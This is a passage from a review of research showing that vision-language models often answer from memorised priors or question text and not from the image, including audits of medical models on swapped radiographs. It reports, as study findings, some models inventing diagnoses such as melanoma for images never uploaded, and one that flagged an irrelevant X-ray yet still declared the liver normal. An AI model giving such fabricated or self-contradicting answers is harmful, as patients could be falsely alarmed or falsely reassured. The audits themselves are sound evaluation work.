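Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On unaltered pictures, all five identified the subjects and gave the correct counts every time. The table gives their average results on altered pictures in the six counting domains. A "familiar" answer is the one that would be right without the alteration or, for the grids, the one that fits the surrounding pattern.

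| Altered subject | Correct answers (%) | Familiar but wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4 | 43.5 |

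Vo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 17.05% over all seven domains, and 11.4% over the six counting domains alone. The seventh domain, illusions, used yes/no questions, and half of its pictures were unaltered. On the altered illusions, where the usual answer had become wrong, the models scored 23.7%, far below the 50% expected by chance.

A model has to use the image to recognise a chicken before it can recall that chickens have two legs, because the words "this animal" don't identify the animal. The models were therefore using the knowledge-recall shortcut, not answering from the words of the question, which would be Clever Hans behaviour in the strict sense. The wording of the question can still strengthen this shortcut. When the team named the subject in the question, for example by writing "Sudoku puzzle" instead of "puzzle", the average accuracy of two models fell by 4.8 points.

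In the grids, the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The team had invented the patterns, so no model could have remembered them. Even so, more than half of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells suggested. The misleading expectation came from elsewhere in the same image, so no language prior was needed.

If models recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it, hiding what makes the subject recognisable should improve accuracy. The team cropped the animal pictures, cut the logos out of their photographs and redrew the other pictures with the surroundings removed or changed. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, while familiar wrong answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so when the models stopped giving the familiar answer, they gave a different wrong answer almost as often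 as the correct one. Cropping may also have made the relevant detail easier to find, so weakening the prior may not explain all of the gain.

### Instructions, longer reasoning and newer models

Asking the models to be careful made little difference. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7.

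Three models, o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, could reason at length before answering. Their accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the length was left to the models, and the longest reasoning may have occurred on the questions that were hardest for them. The difficulty of those questions could then explain the errors. The group with the longest reasoning was also small, with 57 answers from Grok-4, 13 from o4-mini and one from o3. To test whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers would have to set its length and compare the results on the same questions.

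When o4-mini could use code to crop and enlarge pictures, it did so on about 30% of questions and got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. This comparison has the same problem, because the model may have used the tools mainly on questions where they were likely to help.

Among the newest models in the study, from 2025, GPT-5 averaged 30.7% and Grok-4 17.7%. GPT-5 had improved very unevenly, answering 84.7% of questions about chess pieces correctly but only 4.8% of those about animal legs.

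Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found a similar drop on a larger set of 1,469 altered images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, where 51.3% of its answers were the familiar wrong ones. But their prompts drew attention to the usual fact before the question. A model that gives the familiar answer may be following either its own prior or the prompt, so the neutral questions used by Vo and colleagues are better evidence about priors.

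### Measuring how much weight the image gets

When a test alters an object in the image, the model usually gives either the familiar answer or the one in the picture. Xie and Alanwar used a task with a continuous answer, so they could measure how much the image and the text each influenced the answers of six open VLMs.

Each image showed a marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1. An accompanying sentence gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range, and sometimes differed from the image by 0.05 or 0.10. If the marker is at 0.50 in the image and 0.60 in the sentence, and the model answers 0.57, the answer has moved three tenths of the way from the sentence's value to the image's, so the image has a weight of 0.3. The researchers estimated the weights from many trials, varying how blurred the marker was and how wide a range the sentence gave.

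They also tested each model with the image alone and with the sentence alone. They used its errors on these tests to calculate how much weight the image would get from an ideal observer, which weights each source by its reliability. The six models' average image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, and the ideal weights from 0.15 to 0.54. The ideal weight already accounts for how badly a model reads the image, so poor vision can't explain why a model gives the image less weight than the ideal.

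All six models gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. Between 39% and 78% of answers exactly copied the middle of the range in the sentence. Because the weights are averages, a weight of 0.3 can mean that a model copied the text seven times in ten and read the image the other three times, without ever combining them. However, when the marker was sharp and the sentence gave an exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, more than the ideal observer would.

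In a separate experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making bananas purple and stop signs green. They drew a box around each object and asked models for its colour. On clean images, the models reported the altered colour 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object in the question, as in "What color is the banana inside the box?", lowered the probability of the altered colour by only 4 to 9 percentage points compared with calling it "the object". When they removed colour from the photographs, the name had a larger relative effect in five of the six models, as it should when the visual evidence is weaker.

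The image had much more influence in the colour experiment than in the marker experiment, probably because the sentence about the marker stated an answer that the model could copy. In the colour experiment, the word "banana" is only associated with a colour, and the question was about the object in the box.

### Why altered colours and altered counts give different results

The colour experiment seems to contradict the study of altered animals and logos. Models usually reported a purple banana as purple but almost never counted a fifth leg. A difference between the models can't be the main reason for the discrepancy, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested in both studies. In the study by Vo and colleagues, it scored 16.6% on average and counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 0.2% of the time.

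The tasks make very different demands on vision. The recoloured objects filled at least 5% of the photograph, and the box marked where they were. Almost any patch of a purple banana shows its colour, but to detect an extra leg, a model has to find and count every leg, including thin or overlapping ones.

Sun and colleagues gave the same eight models several kinds of altered image, and their results provide some support for this explanation. Familiar wrong answers were most common in counting, at 77.9% on average, followed by altered patterns on fashion items, at 68.4%. The average over all five categories was about 59%.

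The studies also measured different things. Image weight measures how far a conflicting image moves the answer, and accuracy measures how often the answer is exactly right, so the two are not interchangeable. Neither gives a general rate at which VLMs ignore images, because that rate depends on the prompt, how visible the change is and how strong the prior is.

### Deleting image patches and swapping objects

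Another approach is to remove parts of the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave models POPE, a widely used set of test questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and randomly deleted patch embeddings before they reached the language model. With 75% of the embeddings gone, the accuracy of two of the models they tested fell by only about 3%.

With no image at all, the accuracy of the seven models in the main tests fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, which is about chance, so the small effect of deleting most of the embeddings doesn't show that the models were ignoring the images. Lan and colleagues give three possible reasons for the small effect: neighbouring patches may carry much the same information, a rough impression of the scene may be enough for these questions, or language priors may fill the gaps. The image encoder also mixes information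 between patches, so the remaining embeddings may describe parts of the picture whose own embeddings were deleted.

Blacking out parts of the picture before it enters the encoder avoids that last problem. With three quarters of the image black, the models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE. These scores are ambiguous too, because a perfectly grounded model could also get them. Suppose half the right answers are "no", and a model reads the visible part perfectly and says "no" when it can't find the object. Blacking out part of a picture never adds an object, so this model gets every "no" question right. To score 80% overall, it needs to find the object in only 60% of the pictures that contain it, which it could do if many of the objects were large.

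Lan and colleagues therefore also covered the object that the question was about, using only pictures that contained it. The models said "yes" 93% to 99% of the time with the original pictures and 67% to 94% of the time when the object was painted black. A black silhouette in a player's hand can still be recognisable as a baseball glove, so "yes" may be a reasonable answer. Covering the whole rectangle around the object, which hides its outline and some of its surroundings, lowered the rate to between 44% and 84%.

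Swapping the object gives a clearer result because it changes the correct answer. The researchers used the image model Gemini 3 to replace the object with an unrelated one, then asked the same question. The correct answer was now "no", but six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

To find out why, they measured the decision margin,

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes". The margin fell after the swap, so the models had registered some of the change even where their answers stayed the same. A fall in Δ from 4 to 1, for example, lowers the probability of "yes" from 98% to 73% without changing the answer. The margin still tended to be higher after the swap than with no image. Since the question was the same in both cases, the rest of the picture must have been pushing the models towards "yes". A baseball field makes a glove likely even when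 no glove is visible.

This fails the strictest criterion for visual grounding, which is that the answer depends on the relevant region of the image. However, the misleading cue is in the image, and as with the altered animals, the text alone does not lead the model to the wrong answer. Some of the "yes" answers may also have been correct, if the swap left a second example of the object in the picture.

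### Failing to look and failing to see

A model that gives the familiar answer about an altered image may have extracted the relevant visual information but given it too little weight, or it may have been unable to extract that information. These failures need different remedies, since telling a model to rely on the image won't help if it can't detect a fifth leg.

The pictures are clear enough for people. Vo and colleagues showed some of the animal pictures to 78 volunteers for up to two seconds. With two seconds, volunteers counted the legs correctly in 93.8% of the altered pictures. With a fifth of a second, they were right only 50% of the time and gave the familiar answer more often. People also seem to rely on what they know about an animal when they don't have time to see it properly.

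The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count legs, because a model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer correctly without counting. The many wrong answers that give the usual number of legs could come from either poor vision or neglect of the image, since a model that can't make out the legs clearly may also fall back on what it has learned about dogs.

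Weakening a model's prior can help to show whether its errors come from the prior or from poor vision. Vo and colleagues showed models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then added a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. After this, o4-mini gave the familiar answer 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most of its answers were now wrong in other ways, as they would be if the model had poor vision.

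GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same help, but this doesn't prove that it could detect the extra legs. About three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model that answered "five" every time because of the hint would have scored about 75%.

A model that is just bad at counting should also fail when no familiar answer misleads it. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that students had proposed as easy for people but hard for chatbots. The best score on counting things in images was 57.1%, and many models scored between 30% and 40%. The best score on recognising attributes and patterns was 41.7%.

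These scores suggest that weak perception remained a problem in 2026, but they are a poor estimate of how common it is. The counting score rests on 21 questions and the attribute score on six, and the students chose questions that chatbots had already failed. Santelmo and colleagues also did not measure human accuracy or separate questions with a misleading familiar answer from the rest. The benchmark shows that models get such questions wrong, but not whether they ignore the image or misperceive it.

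Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small VLM. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time, whereas the complete VLM was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They concluded that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

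That conclusion needs some qualification because an editing step had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise edited pictures. A test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles avoided this problem and involved no familiar fact. The classifier scored 99.4% and the complete VLM 65.5%, so the VLM used the visual information badly even when there was no memorised answer to override it. The VLM's lower score on animals is consistent with an additional effect of prior knowledge.

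Giving a model a better view also tests whether vision is the obstacle. Sun and colleagues added cropped or enlarged views of the altered region. The more helpful kind of view raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, so these models had probably missed some details in the full picture. The extra views did little or nothing for most of the open models, and in counting even the better kind lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. A close-up of the right region doesn't help a model that counts badly or still relies on its prior.

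A model that has to locate each object before counting it can do much better. Moondream-2B is a small VLM with a counting function that returns the coordinates of every object it finds. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, it got 74.4% of the altered animals right, while the five much larger models averaged 2.1%. A small model with suitable training can therefore detect the extra legs, though this doesn't show that the larger models' encoders had registered them. On the altered game boards, Moondream-2B scored only 1.8%.

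## Audits of medical systems

Researchers can audit a medical model by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's scan. For most findings, medical archives already hold scans of patients who have the finding and of patients who don't, so researchers don't need to create counterfactual images, as they would to show a chicken with an extra leg.

### Why the text predicts medical answers

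Asadi and colleagues suggest that disease rates learned in training help explain why frontier models keep so much of their accuracy on medical benchmarks without the images. Many exam questions also include a patient history that can point to the diagnosis. For example, sudden chest pain in a tall young man suggests a collapsed lung even without the X-ray.

The labels can add a less obvious cue. Software often extracts them from radiologists' written reports, and radiologists tend to mention that a finding is absent when they had a reason to look for it. Whether a finding gets a label therefore depends partly on what the radiologist suspected, much as people's questions about clip-art trees depended on whether the trees were bare.

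Doctors also use disease rates and patient histories, and they should. Clinicians rated medical benchmarks on ten scales in Gu (2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. One scale measures how much patient context a task requires, from none to a full history with laboratory results, and more context counts as more demanding. Another measures whether someone could answer without the image. The clinicians judged that questions from the medical journal JAMA need substantial reasoning but that the text is mostly enough to answer them. They rated questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) high on both reasoning and visual demands.

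A model that answers a JAMA question from the patient's history may be reasoning much as a doctor would. It makes a mistake if it follows the history when a clear scan contradicts it, or if it cites evidence from the scan that it didn't use to reach its answer.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs (X-rays). Five were VLMs. Two were controls that received only the text, and one was a classifier that received only the image. The questions came from three sources related to MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection:

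- 452 questions asked about a finding that was always present and that a radiologist had marked with a box.
- 1,400 asked whether a finding was present, with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers.
- 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph. Most of these sentences contained a deliberate error.

For the questions about findings, the team made two kinds of swap. In a same-label swap, the new radiograph came from another patient who also had the finding or also lacked it. The right answer stayed the same, so a system that changed its answer was reacting to something other than the finding, such as the patient's build or the angle of the X-ray. In an opposite-label swap, the right answer reversed, so a system that could read the finding should have changed its answer.

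The researchers applied both swaps to the questions each system had originally answered correctly. They subtracted the share of answers that changed under the same-label swap from the share that changed under the opposite-label swap. The difference is zero for any system that ignores the image, whether it always answers "yes", always answers "no" or bases its answer on the name of the finding.

| System | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Difference (points) |
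|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

Gemma's difference covers only the questions it answered under both swaps. All the systems fell into the same categories on 1,380 questions about radiographs from a second hospital.

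LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, said "yes" to every question it answered, but Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted copy and did not compare it with the original. When they shortened the prompt, the copy mostly returned nothing or produced sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". A faulty conversion could explain this behaviour, so the result may not apply to the original model. Mistral-Small-4-119B, which the team ran in a compressed version, changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed. It said "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings.

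The other four systems, three VLMs and the image-only classifier, did use the image, but they kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the radiograph showed the opposite. The image-only classifier kept 40.5% without receiving any words, so a kept answer doesn't prove that a system relied on words. A kept answer is wrong for the new radiograph, and the error may come from poor vision as easily as from a language prior. The systems also worked from small images, 224 pixels on each side. Some of the labels may be wrong, since two radiologists who read 200 of the cases disagreed with the labels 14% and 18% of the time.

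A changed answer does not prove that a model detected the disease itself, either. The team matched the replacement radiographs only on the finding in question, so other features could differ. A model might identify a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, just as the Fisher vector classifier identified horses from a source tag.

### What a text-only score of 55.3% means

One of the text-only controls was MedGemma-27B, a medical model that can take images but received none in this study. It scored 55.3% on all questions, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). The other three VLMs scored between 58.2% and 68.8%.

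The control's score is less impressive than it looks in the comparison. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 52.0%, and the control's 55.3% excludes questions it declined to answer. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%. MedGemma-27B said "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. As a result, it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, but only 46.4% on the 1,400 where "yes" and "no" were correct about equally often. Its score mainly reflects how well its tendency to say "yes" fitted the mix of questions. Unlike the text-only model that topped ReXVQA, it was not trained on the benchmark's questions.

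Balanced accuracy removes this effect. It averages a system's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no", so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated it for the 1,976 questions that require the radiograph. Gemma-4-26B, the best VLM, scored 63.4% and the text-only control scored 53.0%. On the questions that both answered, Gemma led the control by 10.4 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B's lead over the control was 7.7 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B's was 4.6.

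These VLMs therefore got only a little information from the radiographs. The image-only classifier, using images of the same size, beat the control by 16.5 points on the questions about findings. The team had trained it on labelled radiographs from the same collection, including some in the test, which gave it an advantage. But on the 1,400 questions, it did slightly worse on the radiographs it had trained on than on the others, so memorised images don't explain its lead. The small images probably contained information that the VLMs failed to use.

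### What happens when the radiograph is missing

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that used the image then gave only "no" answers to questions about findings. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, which were the ones where "no" was right. They would have kept more on a benchmark with more healthy patients, without relying more on the text.

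The models also differed in how they responded without a radiograph. When shown the photograph of the cat, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,562 of the 1,852 questions about findings, on the grounds that the image contained no chest. With no image at all, it declined all 1,852, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered and kept 64% of its correct answers. A no-image test would therefore make Gemma look far more dependent on the radiograph than Qwen. The difference was much smaller under the opposite-label swap, where Gemma changed 53.6% of its correct answers and Qwen changed 48.4%.

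### Covering the evidence

The swaps show whether an answer changes with the finding, but not which part of the radiograph it depends on. The team therefore blacked out the box for each of the 452 findings marked with one. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's.

A black rectangle might change a model's answers wherever it is placed, because radiographs don't normally contain one. To control for this, the team also blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This changed 15.3% of MedGemma's correct answers, 9.6% of Gemma's and 13.5% of Qwen's. Covering the marked region changed far more correct answers than this for MedGemma and Gemma, but only about 4 percentage points more for Qwen.

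Readers can keep a correct answer after losing the marked region because other parts of the image support it. Two radiologists read 100 radiographs with and without the black box over that region. One changed 38% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13%. The three VLMs changed 21% to 28%. The boxes also don't always cover the main evidence. When two radiologists checked 120 of them, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

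A model's confidence did not show whether its answer depended on the marked region. Qwen's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. This gap is unsurprising because borderline answers are the easiest to change, but it means a doctor can't take high confidence as a sign that the model relied on the visible evidence.

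The radiologists were 86% and 82% accurate on a set of 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. The systems were 50% to 73% accurate, but they saw the images at a lower resolution. On a separate set of 80 cases that all had the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by saying "yes" every time. A comparison with doctors therefore needs enough cases without the finding to reveal when a system is doing this.

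### Stress tests of frontier models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, but Gu ran six stress tests on several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and the older GPT-4o. The numbers below come from the preprint.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions. Clinicians had judged that the text was mostly enough to answer the JAMA questions, so the small drop on those does not indicate a fault. Gu then selected NEJM questions that require the image. Without the images, four of the five models still scored 34% to 38% on these questions, against a chance level of 20%. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

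Two further tests changed the answer options. Shuffling their order lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu takes as evidence that the model relied on the position of the options. With images, however, shuffling raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9% and lowered o4-mini's from 58.9% to 55.4%. Most of the scores are consistent with a set of 175 questions, on which a change of 5 points is about nine answers, so chance could account for much of the effect.

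Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. Gu replaced one, two, three and then all four wrong options with other plausible answers, and kept the correct one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No image, original options | No image, four new options | With image, original options | With image, four new options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 17.1 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
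| o3 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 61.7 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 33.7 | 17.1 | 58.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 2.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 |

Without images, the accuracy of the four models that usually answered fell to about chance. If they had memorised the correct answers, they could still have picked them out from among the new options. The fall suggests that they had used the original wrong options to identify the right one. With images, accuracy rose sharply. Gu interprets this as evidence that models use the image more when the text contains fewer cues. A simpler explanation is that the journal's editors had chosen wrong answers that resemble the picture, and that the replacements were easier to rule out by looking at it.

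In a variant of this test, Gu replaced one wrong option with "unknown", the sensible choice for a model without the image. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini instead scored 5 to 9 points higher than before. A model that never picks "unknown" guesses from only four options, which alone raises its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

In the fifth test, Gu replaced each picture with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu concludes that the models had learned associations between particular images and answers instead of interpreting the images. But a model that ignores images can't average more than 50% over such pairs, because it gives the same answer to both versions. GPT-5 averaged 67.5%, so it must have used the pictures for many of the questions. Any patient history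 in the text still described the original case, and a careful doctor would give that history some weight, so the right response to a mismatched picture is less clear than the scoring implies.

In the last test, Gu asked the models to explain their reasoning. On the NEJM questions and the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, this lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Reviewers who read the explanations found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image, and cases where a model misread the image at the start and based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

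The study's models were already old when the journal published it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had successors by June 2026, and the scores may be poor evidence of how those newer models perform. The models' age matters less for the findings about the benchmarks, because if GPT-5 can pick the right answer from cues in the answer options, a stronger model probably can too. To find out whether the results still hold, researchers would have to repeat the six tests on current models. They would need the old questions for comparison and new, unpublished ones because newer models may have learned the old ones in training.

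### Medical training with and without images

Developers often improve medical models by reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original and two that another team had trained further, one on about 23,000 medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with the right image, with a grey image, and with an image from another question.

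The version trained with images was the most accurate overall, at 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original and 56.2% for the version trained on text. But when its image was replaced with a random one, it changed its answer only 39.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Zafar and colleagues infer that 60.2% of its answers ignored the image. That inference is too strong, because the right answer is often the same for the replacement image, especially for yes-or-no questions.

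The drop in changed answers is also ambiguous. A change can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a right one, or one wrong answer into another. Based on the rates that Zafar and colleagues report, about half of the drop came from fewer changes between two wrong answers. Such changes don't show that a model is getting useful information from the image, and it may make fewer of them because it has become more consistent.

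The results on PMC-VQA, a benchmark of varied medical images, are better evidence of a shortcut. Training with images raised accuracy from 50% to 57% when the model was tested with the right image, from 29% to 48% with a grey image, and from 25% to 44% with the wrong image. The version trained on text alone scored only 30% with a grey image. The training questions with images came from PMC-VQA itself, so the model probably learned patterns in the benchmark's wording, even though its training included the images throughout.

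A more striking result has weaker evidence behind it. On PathVQA, which uses microscope images of tissue, the version trained on text scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's summary of the work, says that the actual image had become a distraction. With 100 questions, however, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the wrong images to 5 points in favour of the right ones, so the two conditions may not differ.

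In another example from the summary, Zafar and colleagues replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The version trained with images flagged the mismatch and gave no verdict. The version trained on text also flagged the chest X-ray as unsuitable for judging the liver, but then described the liver as appearing normal. One example gives no rate for either model, but it shows that a model can detect that an image is irrelevant and still answer as if it were relevant. A safeguard that only checks whether the explanation mentions the problem would miss the unsafe answer.

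### Invented diagnoses and failed uploads

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they never sent. The requests covered brain MRI scans, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), tissue slides and photographs of skin. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

The most common results included "normal" and responses without a diagnosis, but diseases together were considerably more common. Many were serious, and the frequent ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This skew may come from the training data, in which the scans people ask about probably show disease more often than scans in general do. The experiment covers only one model, so others may not show the same skew.

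A patient could get such an answer by accident, for example if a photo of a mole fails to upload or the patient forgets to attach it. If the answer doesn't mention that the image is missing, it looks like any other answer about a photo. A false report of melanoma could cause alarm and an unnecessary urgent appointment. A false "normal" might be worse, because someone with melanoma could decide not to see a doctor.

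The software around the model can catch the simplest failures by checking that an image has arrived before it sends the question. It would need further checks to catch a black picture or a scan of the wrong body part. Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing a system's answers to one type of question with and without images. If the two sets look alike, the system is not basing its answers on the images.

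### From benchmarks to clinics

These audits could not have detected harm to patients, because the researchers used stored images or no images, and nobody treated a patient based on the answers. The results show ways a system could fail, but not how often it does so in a clinic, where a doctor may notice the error, or may trust the answer and miss it.

A model's accuracy on stored data is a poor guide to how well it works in practice. *Position*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks in clinical AI, argues that benchmarks can help find promising models but can't justify deploying them. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past cases have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought clinical benefits. To find out whether Clever Hans behaviour harms patients, researchers would have to record which image the model received, what it answered, what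 the doctor did next and what happened to the patient.

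## Measurements inside the model

Tests that change the image show how often, across many questions, a model's answers depend on it. They can't show whether a particular answer came from the image or the words, because they record what the model does with a different image. To find out, researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it answers and the reasoning it writes.

### Dividing the credit between image and text

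Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The heatmaps that exposed the horse-photograph classifier are one example. To compare image and text, researchers often use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a multimodal model, the players are the parts of the input, and the winnings are the probability the model gives to its answer. The Shapley value of a part is the amount it adds to that probability, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

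Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.05 with no input, 0.15 with only a photograph of a banana, 0.65 with only the question, and 0.95 with both. The image adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the question, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The question adds 0.60 or 0.80, so its value is 0.70. In symbols, if v is the probability with the inputs in brackets,

φ_image = ½ [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(question)].

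The two values add up to 0.90, which is the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.95. The text share is 0.70/0.90, or 78%, and the image share is 22%.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) measured how much text and images each contributed to the output of four open models with 7 billion parameters each. They estimated a Shapley value for every piece of text and every image patch by masking random subsets of them, then summed the absolute values for text and image separately. Text contributed more on every task, and accounted for 84% to 97% of the total when the models gave answers. These models date from October 2023 to August 2024, well before the current generation.

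A text share of 90% does not mean that 90% of the answers came from the words. Suppose a model reads colours perfectly and has to name one of four equally common colours. It is never right without the question, right a quarter of the time with the question alone, and always right with both. Its image value is 0.375 and its text value is 0.625, so the text share is 62.5% even though the model needs the image to do better than guessing. If the model never gets the right answer from the image alone, because it isn't told what to look for, the image share can't exceed 50% however well it reads images.

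When the models chose which of two captions fitted a photograph, they were right 99% to 100% of the time, even though their text share was 87% to 96%. A model that ignored the photographs would have scored about 50%, unless the wrong captions were odd enough to spot without looking at the photograph. The models were also tested on GQA, a VQA dataset, and on a version of it balanced to weaken language priors. Text share was only 0 to 4 points lower on the balanced version, while accuracy was 10 to 23 points lower.

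The underlying difficulty is that a Shapley value splits credit evenly when two inputs work together. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses a finer breakdown, called partial information decomposition:

I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.

The left side is the information that vision X_V and language X_L together give about the prediction Y. R is information that either one provides alone, U_V is information that only vision provides, U_L is information that only language provides, and S is information available only from combining them. The Shapley shares are 50% each when either input alone is enough for the right answer, and also when both are necessary and neither helps alone. The model could ignore the image only in the first case.

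Comparing two outputs of the same model avoids some of these problems. Parcalabescu and Frank found that images contributed more to explanations than to answers, with text shares 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations. On VQA questions, the text share of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was 97% for answers and 69% for explanations written afterwards. For mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models, the shares were 85% and 83%. They ask why a model would use the image to explain a decision it had made largely without it. One possible reason is that many answers are a single word or letter, whereas explanations describe the scene, which draws more on the image regardless of what the answer was based on.

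Later measurements also find that text contributes more than visual input, but they show how much the shares depend on the method. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) divided credit among the video, the question and the answer options in six video models. The video's total contribution was less than a third in every model except VideoLLaMA3, and for that model the video's share was much lower when contributions were averaged over frames and words instead of added. For example, if 180 frames contribute 0.01 each and 30 words contribute 0.05 each, the video's share is 55% by totals and 17% by averages. Adding more answer options also raised the video's contribution, so shares from benchmarks with different numbers of options are not comparable.

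Attribution can also miss visual information that reaches the answer indirectly. If the model describes part of the image in its reasoning and then uses those words to answer, a method that traces the answer back only to the words credits the text with information that came from the image. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the evidence was an officer's cap. A method that counted only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. The cap ranked 2nd when every route to the answer was added up, including those through words like "badge" in the model's reasoning.

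### Probing for mirages

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at a given layer. *Mirage Probes* tests whether a probe can use activations recorded with the image present to identify answers that resemble mirages.

The researchers first labelled the answers. They ran each question with and without its image and called the with-image response mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They called it non-mirage-like if the response without the image expressed uncertainty or stated that the model couldn't answer. They left out the remaining cases, in which both responses were confident but different.

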